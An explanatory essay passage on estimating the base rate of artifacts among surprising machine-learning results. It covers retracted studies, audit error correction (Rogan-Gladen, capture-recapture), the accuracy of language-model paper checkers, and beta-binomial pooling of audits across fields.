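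More than a dozen later studies had used the same flawed data. In one, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin claimed to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. They explain in *Retraction Note* that they re-analysed their data after the original retraction and could not reproduce their results. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* dates their retraction to 2025. This could therefore count as one mistaken dataset, two retractions or more than a dozen doubtful papers. The number of papers matters to someone who picks a random study from this literature, but treating them as independent failures would make a single error look like a pattern.

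The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. *Nature*'s reviewers considered this reply and still judged that the evidence no longer supported the affected conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, maintains that its major conclusions are true. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later recounted 5,734 samples and found that many of the original figures were more than 1,000 times too high. Some of the same critics did the recount, so it is not independent, but other laboratories can now check their counts.

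### Surprises that survived

Lists of debunkings omit results that people tried and failed to explain away. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a model could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference that would make this possible. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had replicated the result.

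Two studies confirmed the result in 2021. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained models on images from a mixed population of eye patients and obtained an AUC of 0.80 with the same kind of photograph. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 using software that requires no programming. They kept all of each person's photographs in either the training or the test set, which rules out the leak that invalidated the brain-scan studies.

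The 0.93 is not fully independent of the 2018 result, because both teams used photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Korot and colleagues therefore tested their model at a London eye hospital that used a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, but most of the fall came from patients with disease at the centre of the retina. For the other patients, accuracy was 85.4%. One would expect this if the model used real anatomy that disease can disrupt. The London set had only 252 photographs, however, and a few of those patients may also have been in UK Biobank. The effect is smaller in some populations than Poplin and colleagues reported, but specialists who expected no better than guessing would still find an AUC of 0.80 remarkable. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the features that reveal a patient's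 sex remained elusive in 2026.

The claim that models can recognise a patient's race from X-rays met with open disbelief when the preprint appeared in July 2021, a reaction that Emory School of Medicine's *Reading Race* describes as a firestorm. Gichoya and colleagues had already ruled out body size and the mix of diseases as full explanations, and they tested several others. Black patients tend to have denser bones, but the AUC for identifying them was still about 0.95 after the researchers removed the information about bone density. A ninth of the image was usually enough to identify race, so the signal was not confined to a label in one corner. Models even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the anatomy was no longer discernible.

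The evidence is mixed. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 1,296 X-rays in which the AUC was only 0.66, and suggest that the earlier team's training method may explain the difference. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested a model on sets of X-rays that varied in how race was combined with sex or age. From one extreme to the other, the AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 for sex and 0.85 for age. They conclude that such confounders may be the main cause of the predictions. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because even at the lowest AUC the model kept about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

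Both results belong in a tally of artifacts as cases that were checked and held up. Leaving them out inflates the artifact rate, but the rate can't be estimated from them alone, because they are famous partly for having held up, and less interesting confirmations probably went unpublished.

### The neural network that learned the weather

The best-known debunking in machine learning may never have happened. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without came from a sunny one.

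The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions of the story going back to 1992. Depending on the version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under cloud, or the clue was the time of day or how the film was developed. The network distinguishes tanks from forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood models, and the story is set anywhere from the early years of neural networks to the 1991 Gulf War. Several people searched for an original report for more than five years and found only writers citing each other.

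A real project in the early 1960s did train a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Its published account mentions no such failure, and Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled that the method performed well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The researchers were already processing photographs in a way that removed differences in overall brightness. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, speaking from the audience at a conference, suggested that such a network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Over the years, people seem to have turned his suggestion into a finding. We can't rule out that an army once made this mistake, but there is no identifiable study to count.

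Neil Fraser, who retold the story in 1998, wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this didn't really matter. He may be right if the story is only a warning about biased data, but it matters when estimating a base rate. Counting an apocryphal story adds an artifact to the numerator with no actual result behind it, and each new version mistaken for a separate case adds another.

Researchers deliberately trained a neural network to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow, to see whether people would notice the mistake. In 2017 a writer mistakenly reported that the network had learned to do this by accident.

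## How to correct for audits that miss flaws or see false ones

An audit can give the wrong rate even if it samples papers at random and publishes every verdict, because auditors miss flaws that a paper doesn't reveal and sometimes flag sound work. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their correction also works for audits.

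### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An audit's sensitivity is the share of flawed papers it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound papers it passes. Suppose a field has 1,100 papers, of which 500 have a serious flaw. An auditor with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% catches 300 of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 30 of the 600 sound ones. The auditor therefore reports 330 flawed papers, or 30%, when the true rate is about 45%.

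In general, the observed rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in the same way:

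true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented field, this is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.55, or 45%.

The correction fails if an auditor flags sound papers as often as flawed ones, because its denominator is zero. Kapoor and Narayanan's civil-war review would have had this problem if they had only read the papers, because they would have flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a rate from such an audit.

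### When specificity is uncertain

The table shows the corrected rate for an auditor who catches 60% of flawed papers. One column is for an audit that flags 30% of papers, and the other is for one that flags 7%, the highest rate that the neuroimaging review by Sulaimanov and colleagues could support.

| Specificity | Audit flags 30% | Audit flags 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 12% |
| 98% | 48% | 9% |
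| 95% | 45% | 4% |
| 93% | 43% | 0% |
| 90% | 40% | Impossible |
| 80% | 25% | Impossible |
| 70% | 0% | Impossible |

If the corrected share of flawed papers is negative, the assumed error rates don't fit the audit. An auditor who wrongly flags 10% of sound papers and catches 60% of flawed ones would flag at least 10% of any large collection, so an audit that flagged only 7% rules out that combination. When most papers are sound, even a low rate of false alarms can account for everything the audit flagged.

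Auditors estimate their specificity from papers they know to be sound, and they rarely have many of these. If an auditor passes 19 out of 20 sound papers, the estimate is 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. If the auditor then flags 30% of the papers being audited, the corrected rate could be from 14% to 50%, even if the auditor's sensitivity is exactly 60%. Passing 190 out of 200 sound papers would narrow that range to between 41% and 48%.

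Edwards and colleagues give a medical example. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had measured the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If one more of those 32 people had tested positive, the estimate would have been negative.

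An early COVID-19 study shows how much this can matter. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and found them in 50. After adjusting the figures to match the county's population, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of reported cases. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treated the test's error rates as uncertain and obtained a range of 0% to 1.8%. The test had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. That rate suggests about 17 false positives among the 3,330, but a rate one percentage point higher would explain all 50.

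Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, the correction's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11, compared with less than 3 for 0.38. In one comparison of two models, correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on the other put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the right answer. An auditor's specificity in radiology may likewise be a poor guide to the same auditor's specificity in law, where the verdict can depend on how strictly the auditor reads the word "predict".

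### Estimating missed flaws from two auditors

Measuring sensitivity usually requires a set of papers whose flaws are already known. Capture-recapture avoids this by comparing the findings of two auditors. Biologists use it to count animals such as deer. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied the same reasoning to misprints. Suppose two auditors independently check the same papers. The first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, of which 12 are the same. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 30, or 40%. If that auditor catches 40% of all flaws, and caught 24, there must be about 60:

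total flaws = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The auditors found 42 different flaws between them, so about 18 remain undetected. Based on the overlap, the estimated sensitivity is 50% for the first auditor (who found 12 of the second auditor's 24) and 40% for the second.

This assumes that a flaw found by one auditor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 88 flaws, 16 easy and 72 hard.

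| | Number | First auditor finds | Second auditor finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Hard flaws | 72 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| **All flaws** | **88** | **30** | **24** | **12** |

The totals are again 30, 24 and 12, so the formula still gives 60 flaws, 28 too few. The flaws both auditors find are mostly easy ones, which makes it look as though they have found most of the flaws. If the papers also contain 50 bugs visible only in the code, and both auditors read only the text, the estimate remains 60.

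False alarms raise the estimate. If six of the flaws that only the first auditor reported and six that only the second reported were mistaken, the correct estimate is 24 × 18 / 12 = 36. Somebody therefore has to verify the findings before using the formula.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand and colleagues tested these methods on inspections by NASA professionals of software requirements documents with known defects. Most estimates were too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Audits with two reviewers, such as those of Arp and colleagues and Destefanis and colleagues, therefore have too few reviewers to reliably estimate how many flaws both missed, and would at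 best suggest a minimum.

### Checking thousands of papers with language models

Language models can cheaply check far more papers than human auditors could read. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Each paper cost less than $0.50 to check. The checker looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and the tables, then reviewed its own findings to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

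The checker found "potentially substantive" mistakes in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. A mistake counted as substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that wasn't obvious. In one paper, an error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results, and an invalid proof can make a theoretical result an artifact. Another paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. A human reviewer agreed that this mistake was substantive because it could mislead readers, but a misstated dataset size probably can't produce a high score. The 24% to 36% is therefore not an artifact rate, even if every flag is correct.

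Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's precision, the share of its flags that were right, by examining 316 flags in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 (83%). Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting PDFs to text, such as a lost square root that made a correct formula look wrong. To measure recall, which is sensitivity counted per mistake instead of per paper, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them.

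These figures allow a rough correction to the average:

4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.4 mistakes per paper

The two error rates may not apply to all 2,500 papers. The 60 papers used to measure precision all had at least one potentially substantive flag, so that measurement may have verification bias. Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues note that an earlier researcher made this argument about software. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) instead used real errors in the proofs and equations of retracted mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught just over half of them. But people had already noticed those errors, so they may have been easier to find than most.

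The Rogan-Gladen formula requires specificity, and the checker's precision of 83% can't be used in its place. At 4.66 flags per paper, that precision means about 0.8 false flags per paper. If false flags fell at random, more than half of papers with no mistakes would receive at least one. Correcting the share of papers with substantive mistakes would require knowing how often the checker reports a substantive mistake in a paper that has none. Bianchi and colleagues did not measure this. For the ICLR papers, assuming a sensitivity of 60%, the 24% would become 34% if specificity were 95%, but 10% if it were 80%.

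*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) included papers without planted errors to check for false alarms. For most of the 12 systems tested, fewer than 10% of the flags were false. Sensitivity, the share of planted errors caught, varied much more, differing by about 50 percentage points among three leading models given the same prompt. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81% of planted errors in machine-learning papers but only 61% in astrophysics papers, so its error rates in one field would not apply to the other.

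### Why leakage is hard to spot in a text

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The best score in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which used papers from eight subject areas, was similar at 71.6%.

Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 errors and missed seven. In all seven, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one case, Litvak removed the study's preregistration details and the researchers' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged this, even though without that information readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one.

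The seven errors that every system missed also show that the systems are far from independent. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, all 11 would have missed the same error less than once in 6,000 cases, but they did so in seven of 100. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which accounts for some of the overlap, though even different companies' models tend not to notice when information is missing. Capture-recapture would not have revealed those seven errors, because it extrapolates only from errors that at least one auditor finds.

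Leakage is often an omission too. A team that shuffles brain-scan slices before splitting them seldom reports that it tested the model on the same people it trained on. Its paper just doesn't mention keeping each person's slices in a single split. Language models that read such a paper are therefore likely to catch less leakage than their overall scores suggest. The checker in *To Err Is Human* is even less informative about leakage, because its instructions excluded comments on experimental design.

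Litvak suggests estimating how common each type of error is by dividing the number found by the share of such errors that systems usually catch. This does not work for errors that no system catches. It also requires knowing which findings are real, and Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments probably identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked how many.

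*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) tests more directly whether models can spot leakage. It uses a 2021 paper by Liu and Szirányi about recognising rescue gestures from a drone, for which six members of a laboratory performed ten gestures on camera. Liu and Szirányi trained a model on 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and reported 99% accuracy on the test set. They did not say that they kept each person's data in only one of the sets. If they split the data at random, the model could have learned how those six people move, which is called subject leakage.

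Varga gave the paper to six language models from different companies, and all six concluded that it had subject leakage. Litvak's results would suggest that fewer would have found it, because the models had to notice something the paper didn't describe. However, Varga's prompt asked whether the method was free from leakage and told the models to examine the evaluation, the learning curves and the table of errors. Without such a prompt, a model might not have raised the issue.

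Varga also didn't include a sound paper for comparison. A model that reports leakage in every paper would have passed this test, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The agreement between six models doesn't rule this out, since all of them could tend to answer yes. A better test would use many pairs of papers that are identical except for how they split the data. If models reported leakage in 90% of the leaky versions and 60% of the sound ones, a report of leakage would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

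In a count of debunkings, the gesture paper belongs with the flawed studies rather than with those whose effect disappeared. Varga makes a strong case that the test was not independent, but did not repeat the experiment with new people, so the true accuracy is unknown.

### When critics and researchers disagree

Critics can wrongly debunk genuine results, and the share of debunkings that are mistaken is higher when artifacts are rare. Suppose critics catch 60% of artifacts and wrongly debunk 5% of genuine results. If 45% of results are artifacts, about 9% of the debunkings are mistaken, but if only 10% are artifacts, that share rises to about 43%. Companies can also misjudge their own models, and Anthropic later revised one of its published diagnoses.

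A long dispute over chip design shows how hard it can be to decide who is right. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those of human engineers. The system learned by trial and error, and practised on earlier chips before starting on a new one.

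In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an independent assessment of Google's method. They reconstructed the parts Google had not released and compared the method with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Both often did better than Google's method. If that finding is right, Google's result looked impressive partly because its baseline was weak.

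Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the critics had not run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the critics had skipped pre-training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many of the programs that gather experience for training, stopped training too early, and tested the method on older chip designs. The critics did have a reason for skipping pre-training, because Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time and the documentation for its code said that training from scratch gave results at least as good as the published ones. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and left it in place, with an addendum.

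The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Google has used the system's layouts in its own AI chips, which strongly supports the claim that it can produce usable layouts. It is less clear whether the system beats the best alternatives, because the critics' comparison was public but left out a part of the method that Google considers essential, while Google's evidence came largely from private chip designs. If a third group tested the full method against well-tuned alternatives on modern chips, the results would be much stronger evidence than another exchange between the same people.

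In a base-rate estimate, the claim to beat the alternatives should count as one disputed case, because recording it as an artifact would ignore the reply and recording it as genuine would treat a flaw in the critique as evidence for the original claim. If the critics' experiment was uninformative, the probability that the result is an artifact goes back to what it was before they ran it.

Disputed cases should stay in the denominator. Suppose investigators examine 50 results and find 15 clear artifacts, 30 genuine results and five still in dispute. The artifact rate is then between 30% and 40%, depending on how the disputes turn out. Dropping the five would give a single figure of 33%, but it would also remove some of the most prominent results, because people are most willing to keep arguing about those. If the person compiling the count thinks each disputed result has a 60% chance of being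 an artifact, the five add three expected artifacts, for an expected rate of 36%.

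## How to combine audits from different fields into one prior

Many surprising results come from fields that nobody has audited, so a prior for them has to come from audits of other fields. Pooling all the audited papers gives the most weight to the fields whose reviewers read the most papers. The 20 reviews with known denominators in Kapoor and Narayanan's list together found flaws in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%, but the review of legal papers alone supplies 156 of the 560, more than a quarter. If its reviewers had read ten times as many papers and found the same share flawed, the pooled rate would have risen to 77% without any new evidence about other fields.

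Summing the papers also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The 55% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the 1,014 papers were independent draws from one population, but papers in one field share datasets and habits, and the same reviewers judged them. The 171st legal paper therefore adds almost nothing to what the first few showed about fields in general. Counting each review once gives an average of 56% with a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin covers only the uncertainty about the average, and a new field may be far from average.

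### Fitting a beta distribution

A beta distribution describes how likely each possible value of an unknown share is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it clusters more tightly around that mean as α + β grows. Under Beta(1, 1), every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, while Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of the probability between 40% and 60%.

The beta-binomial model uses this distribution in two steps. It first draws a flaw rate for each field from the beta distribution. The number of flawed papers in an audit of that field then varies by chance around the number expected from that rate, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* (Young-Xu and Chan, 2008) presents the model as a valid way to combine rates that differ between studies by more than chance alone would explain.

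The simplest way to fit it is by moments, which means choosing α and β to match the mean and variance of the data. The 20 rates have a mean of 0.563 and a variance of 0.0758. Part of that variance is sampling noise, because a review of a few papers can miss its field's true rate by luck. For a rate *p* found in *n* papers, the noise is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which averages 0.0086 over the 20 reviews. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.0672, or a standard deviation between reviews of 0.26. Then:

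α + β = mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1 = 0.563 × 0.437 / 0.0672 − 1 = 2.66

Multiplying 2.66 by the mean gives α = 1.5, which leaves β = 1.2. Under Beta(1.5, 1.2), the middle 80% of fields have flaw rates between 19% and 90%. A flat distribution would put them between 10% and 90%, so the average of 56% is almost no guide to the flaw rate in an unaudited field.

The fit also shows why large reviews should get so little extra weight. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* gives the correlation between two cases from the same group as 1 / (α + β + 1), which is 0.27 here. At that correlation, the 171 legal papers provide as much information about the average across fields as 3.6 independent papers, and a review of 15 papers provides as much as 3.1.

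Later audits flatten the distribution further. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) found leakage in 61 of 95 papers (64%) that try to detect schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) rated 6 of 44 studies (14%) at high risk of leakage, and another 11 described their methods too vaguely to judge. In the neuroimaging review by Sulaimanov and colleagues, the rate was at most 7%. The rates in these three neighbouring fields differ almost as widely as those in law and software engineering. Adding these three audits and the audit of software defect prediction to the 20 reviews lowers the mean to 52% and gives roughly Beta(1.2, 1.1).

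The true average is probably lower than either figure, since Kapoor and Narayanan's list contains only reviews that found errors. Some of the spread also seems to come from the reviewers, since the two radiology reviews differ widely (26% and 78%).

### What a small local audit is worth

An audit of papers from the new result's own field updates the beta distribution by simple addition:

estimated rate = (α + flawed papers found) / (α + β + papers audited)

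The sum α + β therefore acts like a number of papers already audited, here 2.7. A case study for the statistics program Stan subtracts two from this sum, because a flat prior already counts as two papers. By this measure, all 20 reviews together add only 0.7 of a paper.

Suppose someone draws ten papers at random from their own field and finds serious flaws in two. The estimate becomes (1.5 + 2) / (2.7 + 10), or 28%, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 13% and 44%. Treating the 1,014 papers as one sample would instead give 562 out of 1,024, leaving the estimate at 55%.

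Past data can be much more informative when groups resemble each other. In an example from the Harvard course AM207, 70 earlier experiments recorded how many laboratory rats developed tumours. In a new experiment, 4 of 14 rats (29%) did, and taking the earlier experiments into account lowers the estimated tumour rate to 22%. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a drug trial for a spinal disease that used past placebo patients in the same way. The earlier trials counted as 43 patients, so the new trial put only six people on placebo, alongside 24 on the drug.

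| Past data | Fitted distribution | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo response in 8 trials, 533 patients | Beta(11, 32) | 43 patients |
| Safety of antifungal drugs in 41 treatment groups | Beta(1.2, 34.7) | 36 patients |
| Tumours in 70 rat experiments | Beta(1.4, 8.8) | 10 rats |
| Flaws in 20 reviews, 1,014 papers | Beta(1.5, 1.2) | 2.7 papers |

(The rat figure is somewhat low because AM207 matched the variance without first removing the sampling noise.) More past data of the same kind would not help much. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) gives an example in which 363 patients with a bowel disease count as only about 21 for predicting a new trial. Given how much the researchers expected trials to differ, even an unlimited number of past patients would have counted as only about 23.

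Audits of machine-learning papers are limited in the same way. Auditing another thousand fields would give a very precise average artifact rate, but a prediction of the next field's rate would still typically be off by 26 percentage points. Auditing papers from that field reduces the error quickly.

| Papers audited in the result's own field | Typical error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26 points |
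| 5 | 15 points |
| 10 | 12 points |
| 20 | 9 points |
| 100 | 4 points |

Auditing ten papers more than halves the error, and auditing another ten removes only three more points. A local auditor also decides what counts as a flaw, instead of inheriting the definitions of 20 different teams. The papers have to be drawn at random, though, because someone who picks the ten most like the surprising result will probably pick impressive ones, and the rate will then already include part of the effect of surprise.

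### Choosing a reference class

A result's "own field" can mean several things. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice is sensible when one class contains the other. For example, an audit of EEG studies of schizophrenia is a better guide to a new study of that kind than an audit of all medical papers, provided it covers enough studies.

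Reichenbach's rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. For example, an EEG study of schizophrenia might come from a team that discusses external validation at length. The probability of leakage is 64% based on the EEG papers, but at most 7% based on Sulaimanov and colleagues' review, whose search favoured papers that discuss such issues. Reichenbach's answer was to collect data on the overlap, but nobody has audited papers that belong to both classes.

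Other philosophers think one can often draw a reasonable conclusion without waiting. One approach assumes that the two features are independent, both among flawed papers and among sound ones. The odds then combine:

odds for the overlap = odds in the first class × odds in the second class / odds in the wider population

Combining 64% and 7% with a population rate of 56% gives about 10%. With a population rate of 30%, the result is 24%, because 64% is then stronger evidence of a problem and 7% is weaker evidence against one. The calculation therefore still depends on the average across fields, which is poorly known, and on an assumption of independence that nobody has checked.

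The reference class problem remains even if we treat probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises on every major interpretation of probability, and in practice a person still has to decide which frequencies should guide the belief. The problem is milder for someone who rates hundreds of results, such as a journal editor. If two reference classes imply very different flaw rates for the same hundred papers, the editor can audit a sample of them to find out which class was misleading.

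For a single result, partial pooling uses both a narrow class with few cases and a broad one that fits badly. It estimates the narrow class's rate as a weighted average of that class's own rate and the broader average, and the class's own rate gets more weight the more cases it has. In the example of two flaws in ten papers, those ten papers get 79% of the weight (10 / 12.7) and the 20 reviews get the rest.

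Stan's case study uses the success rates of 18 baseball players over their first 45 attempts at a hit in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the highest rate, 40%, and Max Alvis the lowest, 16%. Complete pooling would predict the average, 27%, for everyone, while no pooling would predict that each player keeps his early rate. Over the rest of the season Clemente's rate was 35% and Alvis's was 20%, so the best forecast for both was between those two predictions. For the same reason, an audit that finds every paper flawed, as two of the 20 reviews did, probably overstates its field's rate.

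Partial pooling assumes that nothing is known beforehand that distinguishes the groups. AM207 notes that if some of the rat experiments came from the same laboratory, the model should have another level that groups experiments by laboratory. Papers could likewise be grouped by subfield within each field. Twenty reviews are too few to estimate many such levels, so in practice the grouping mostly depends on judgement.

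Another option is to average over several classes and let new data change their weights. Weber and colleagues mix the prior from past trials with a vague prior, whose weight they interpret as the probability that the past trials are irrelevant. Suppose an auditor expects a field to resemble its neighbour, whose audit suggests a Beta(12, 8) prior, which has a mean of 60% and counts as much as 20 papers. The auditor gives this prior a weight of 80% and a flat prior 20%, then checks ten papers from the new field.

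If six are flawed, the weight on the neighbouring field's prior rises from 80% to 90%, and the estimate is 60%. If only one is flawed, the neighbouring field looks like a poor comparison. That outcome had a probability of 0.7% under that field's prior and 9.1% under the flat prior, so the weight on the field's prior falls from 80% to 23%. The estimate is then 23%, compared with 43% for an auditor who had trusted the neighbouring field completely.

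### The whole chain for an academic result

Suppose a team announces that its model predicts from a minute of speech who will develop Parkinson's disease within five years, with an AUC of 0.90 where specialists had expected 0.75. Nobody has investigated the study, but an auditor has read ten random papers from the same field and found serious flaws in two. That gives an estimated field rate of 28%.

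The auditor worked from the text alone, with a sensitivity of perhaps 60% and a specificity of 95%. Correcting for this raises the flaw rate from 28% to (0.28 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 42%. If a flaw in this field is enough to produce an ordinary result 30% of the time, about 12.5% of ordinary results are artifacts, or odds of 1 to 7. If artifacts surprise specialists four times as often as genuine results do, the odds for a surprising result are 4 to 7. The artifact prior is therefore 36%.

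Each of these inputs is uncertain. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Resulting artifact prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field rate | 28% | 13% to 44% | 15% to 52% |
| Detection (sensitivity / specificity) | 60% / 95% | 80% / 90% to 50% / 100% | 25% to 45% |
| Probability that the flaw suffices | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 15% to 62% |
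| Likelihood ratio of surprise | 4 | 2 to 8 | 22% to 53% |

The probability that the flaw is enough to produce the result matters most, but audits never measure it. Its range must be wide because the same leak can have very different effects. In Sharma's benchmark, selecting features on all the data raised the AUC by 0.05 on a small dataset of flower measurements and hardly at all on a breast-cancer dataset. The effect also depends on the method of analysis. When Racz and Csukly used all the data to choose half of several hundred EEG measurements for decision trees, the leak made a negligible difference. When they kept only the ten best measurements and used another type of model, the same leak added 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on the same three datasets.

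The size of the claimed improvement also matters. Roth notes that an extra 0.04 of AUC can decide a prediction contest, where only the ranking matters. The same 0.04 would explain little of the jump from 0.75 to 0.90 in the speech study.

If the four errors are independent and each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the combined range is roughly 10% to 70%. This is wide, but the calculation can show where more work would help. Rerunning a few of the field's flawed papers without their flaws might narrow the probability that a flaw suffices to between 0.2 and 0.4. With the other inputs at their middle values, that would put the prior between 27% and 45%. The local audit has already made a large difference, since the same steps would have given 61% if they had started from the 56% average of the 20 reviews.

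The last two steps make it easy to count the effect of a leak twice. A leak that adds a lot to a score is more likely to account for the result, and it also makes flawed papers more surprising than sound ones. In the EEG studies, the median best accuracy was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without, a gap of 11 points. Six papers tested their models both with and without keeping each person's recordings on one side of the split, and the average difference was also 11 points. The two gaps probably reflect much the same inflation.

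If a likelihood ratio for surprise is applied afterwards, the probability that a flaw is enough to produce the result has to describe ordinary papers, or surprise will be counted twice. For example, among 1,000 papers from the speech field, 420 would have a flaw and 125 would be artifacts. If 40% of artifacts and 10% of genuine results are surprising, there are 50 surprising artifacts, 30 surprising papers with a harmless flaw and 58 surprising papers with no flaw. So 50 of the 138 surprising results are artifacts, or 36%, as before.

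Suppose an analyst looks only at the 80 surprising papers with flaws and finds that the flaw explains the result in 50 of them, or 62.5%. Multiplying this by the field rate of 42% and then applying the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 59%. This counts the surprise twice, because the 62.5% was already high as a result of those papers being surprising. Multiplying the 62.5% instead by the share of surprising papers that have a flaw, 80 in 138, gives the correct answer, again 36%, with no further adjustment.

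## Surprising capabilities of frontier models: benchmark scores and mathematical proofs

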